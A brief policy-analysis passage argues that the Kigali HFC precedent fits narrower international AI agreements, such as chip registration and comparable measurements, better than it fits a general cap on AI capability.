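The sceptics have the stronger argument about a general cap on AI, because AI lacks most of the features that made HFC cuts acceptable. Kigali offered reluctant states later deadlines and a different way to get the same cooling, and neither has a safe equivalent for a state that wants the most capable AI. The precedent is more useful for narrower agreements to register chips, publish comparable measurements or block abilities that few customers want. States would give up less under these agreements, and they could use the registers and inspectors to check compliance with a stricter limit if they later wanted one.
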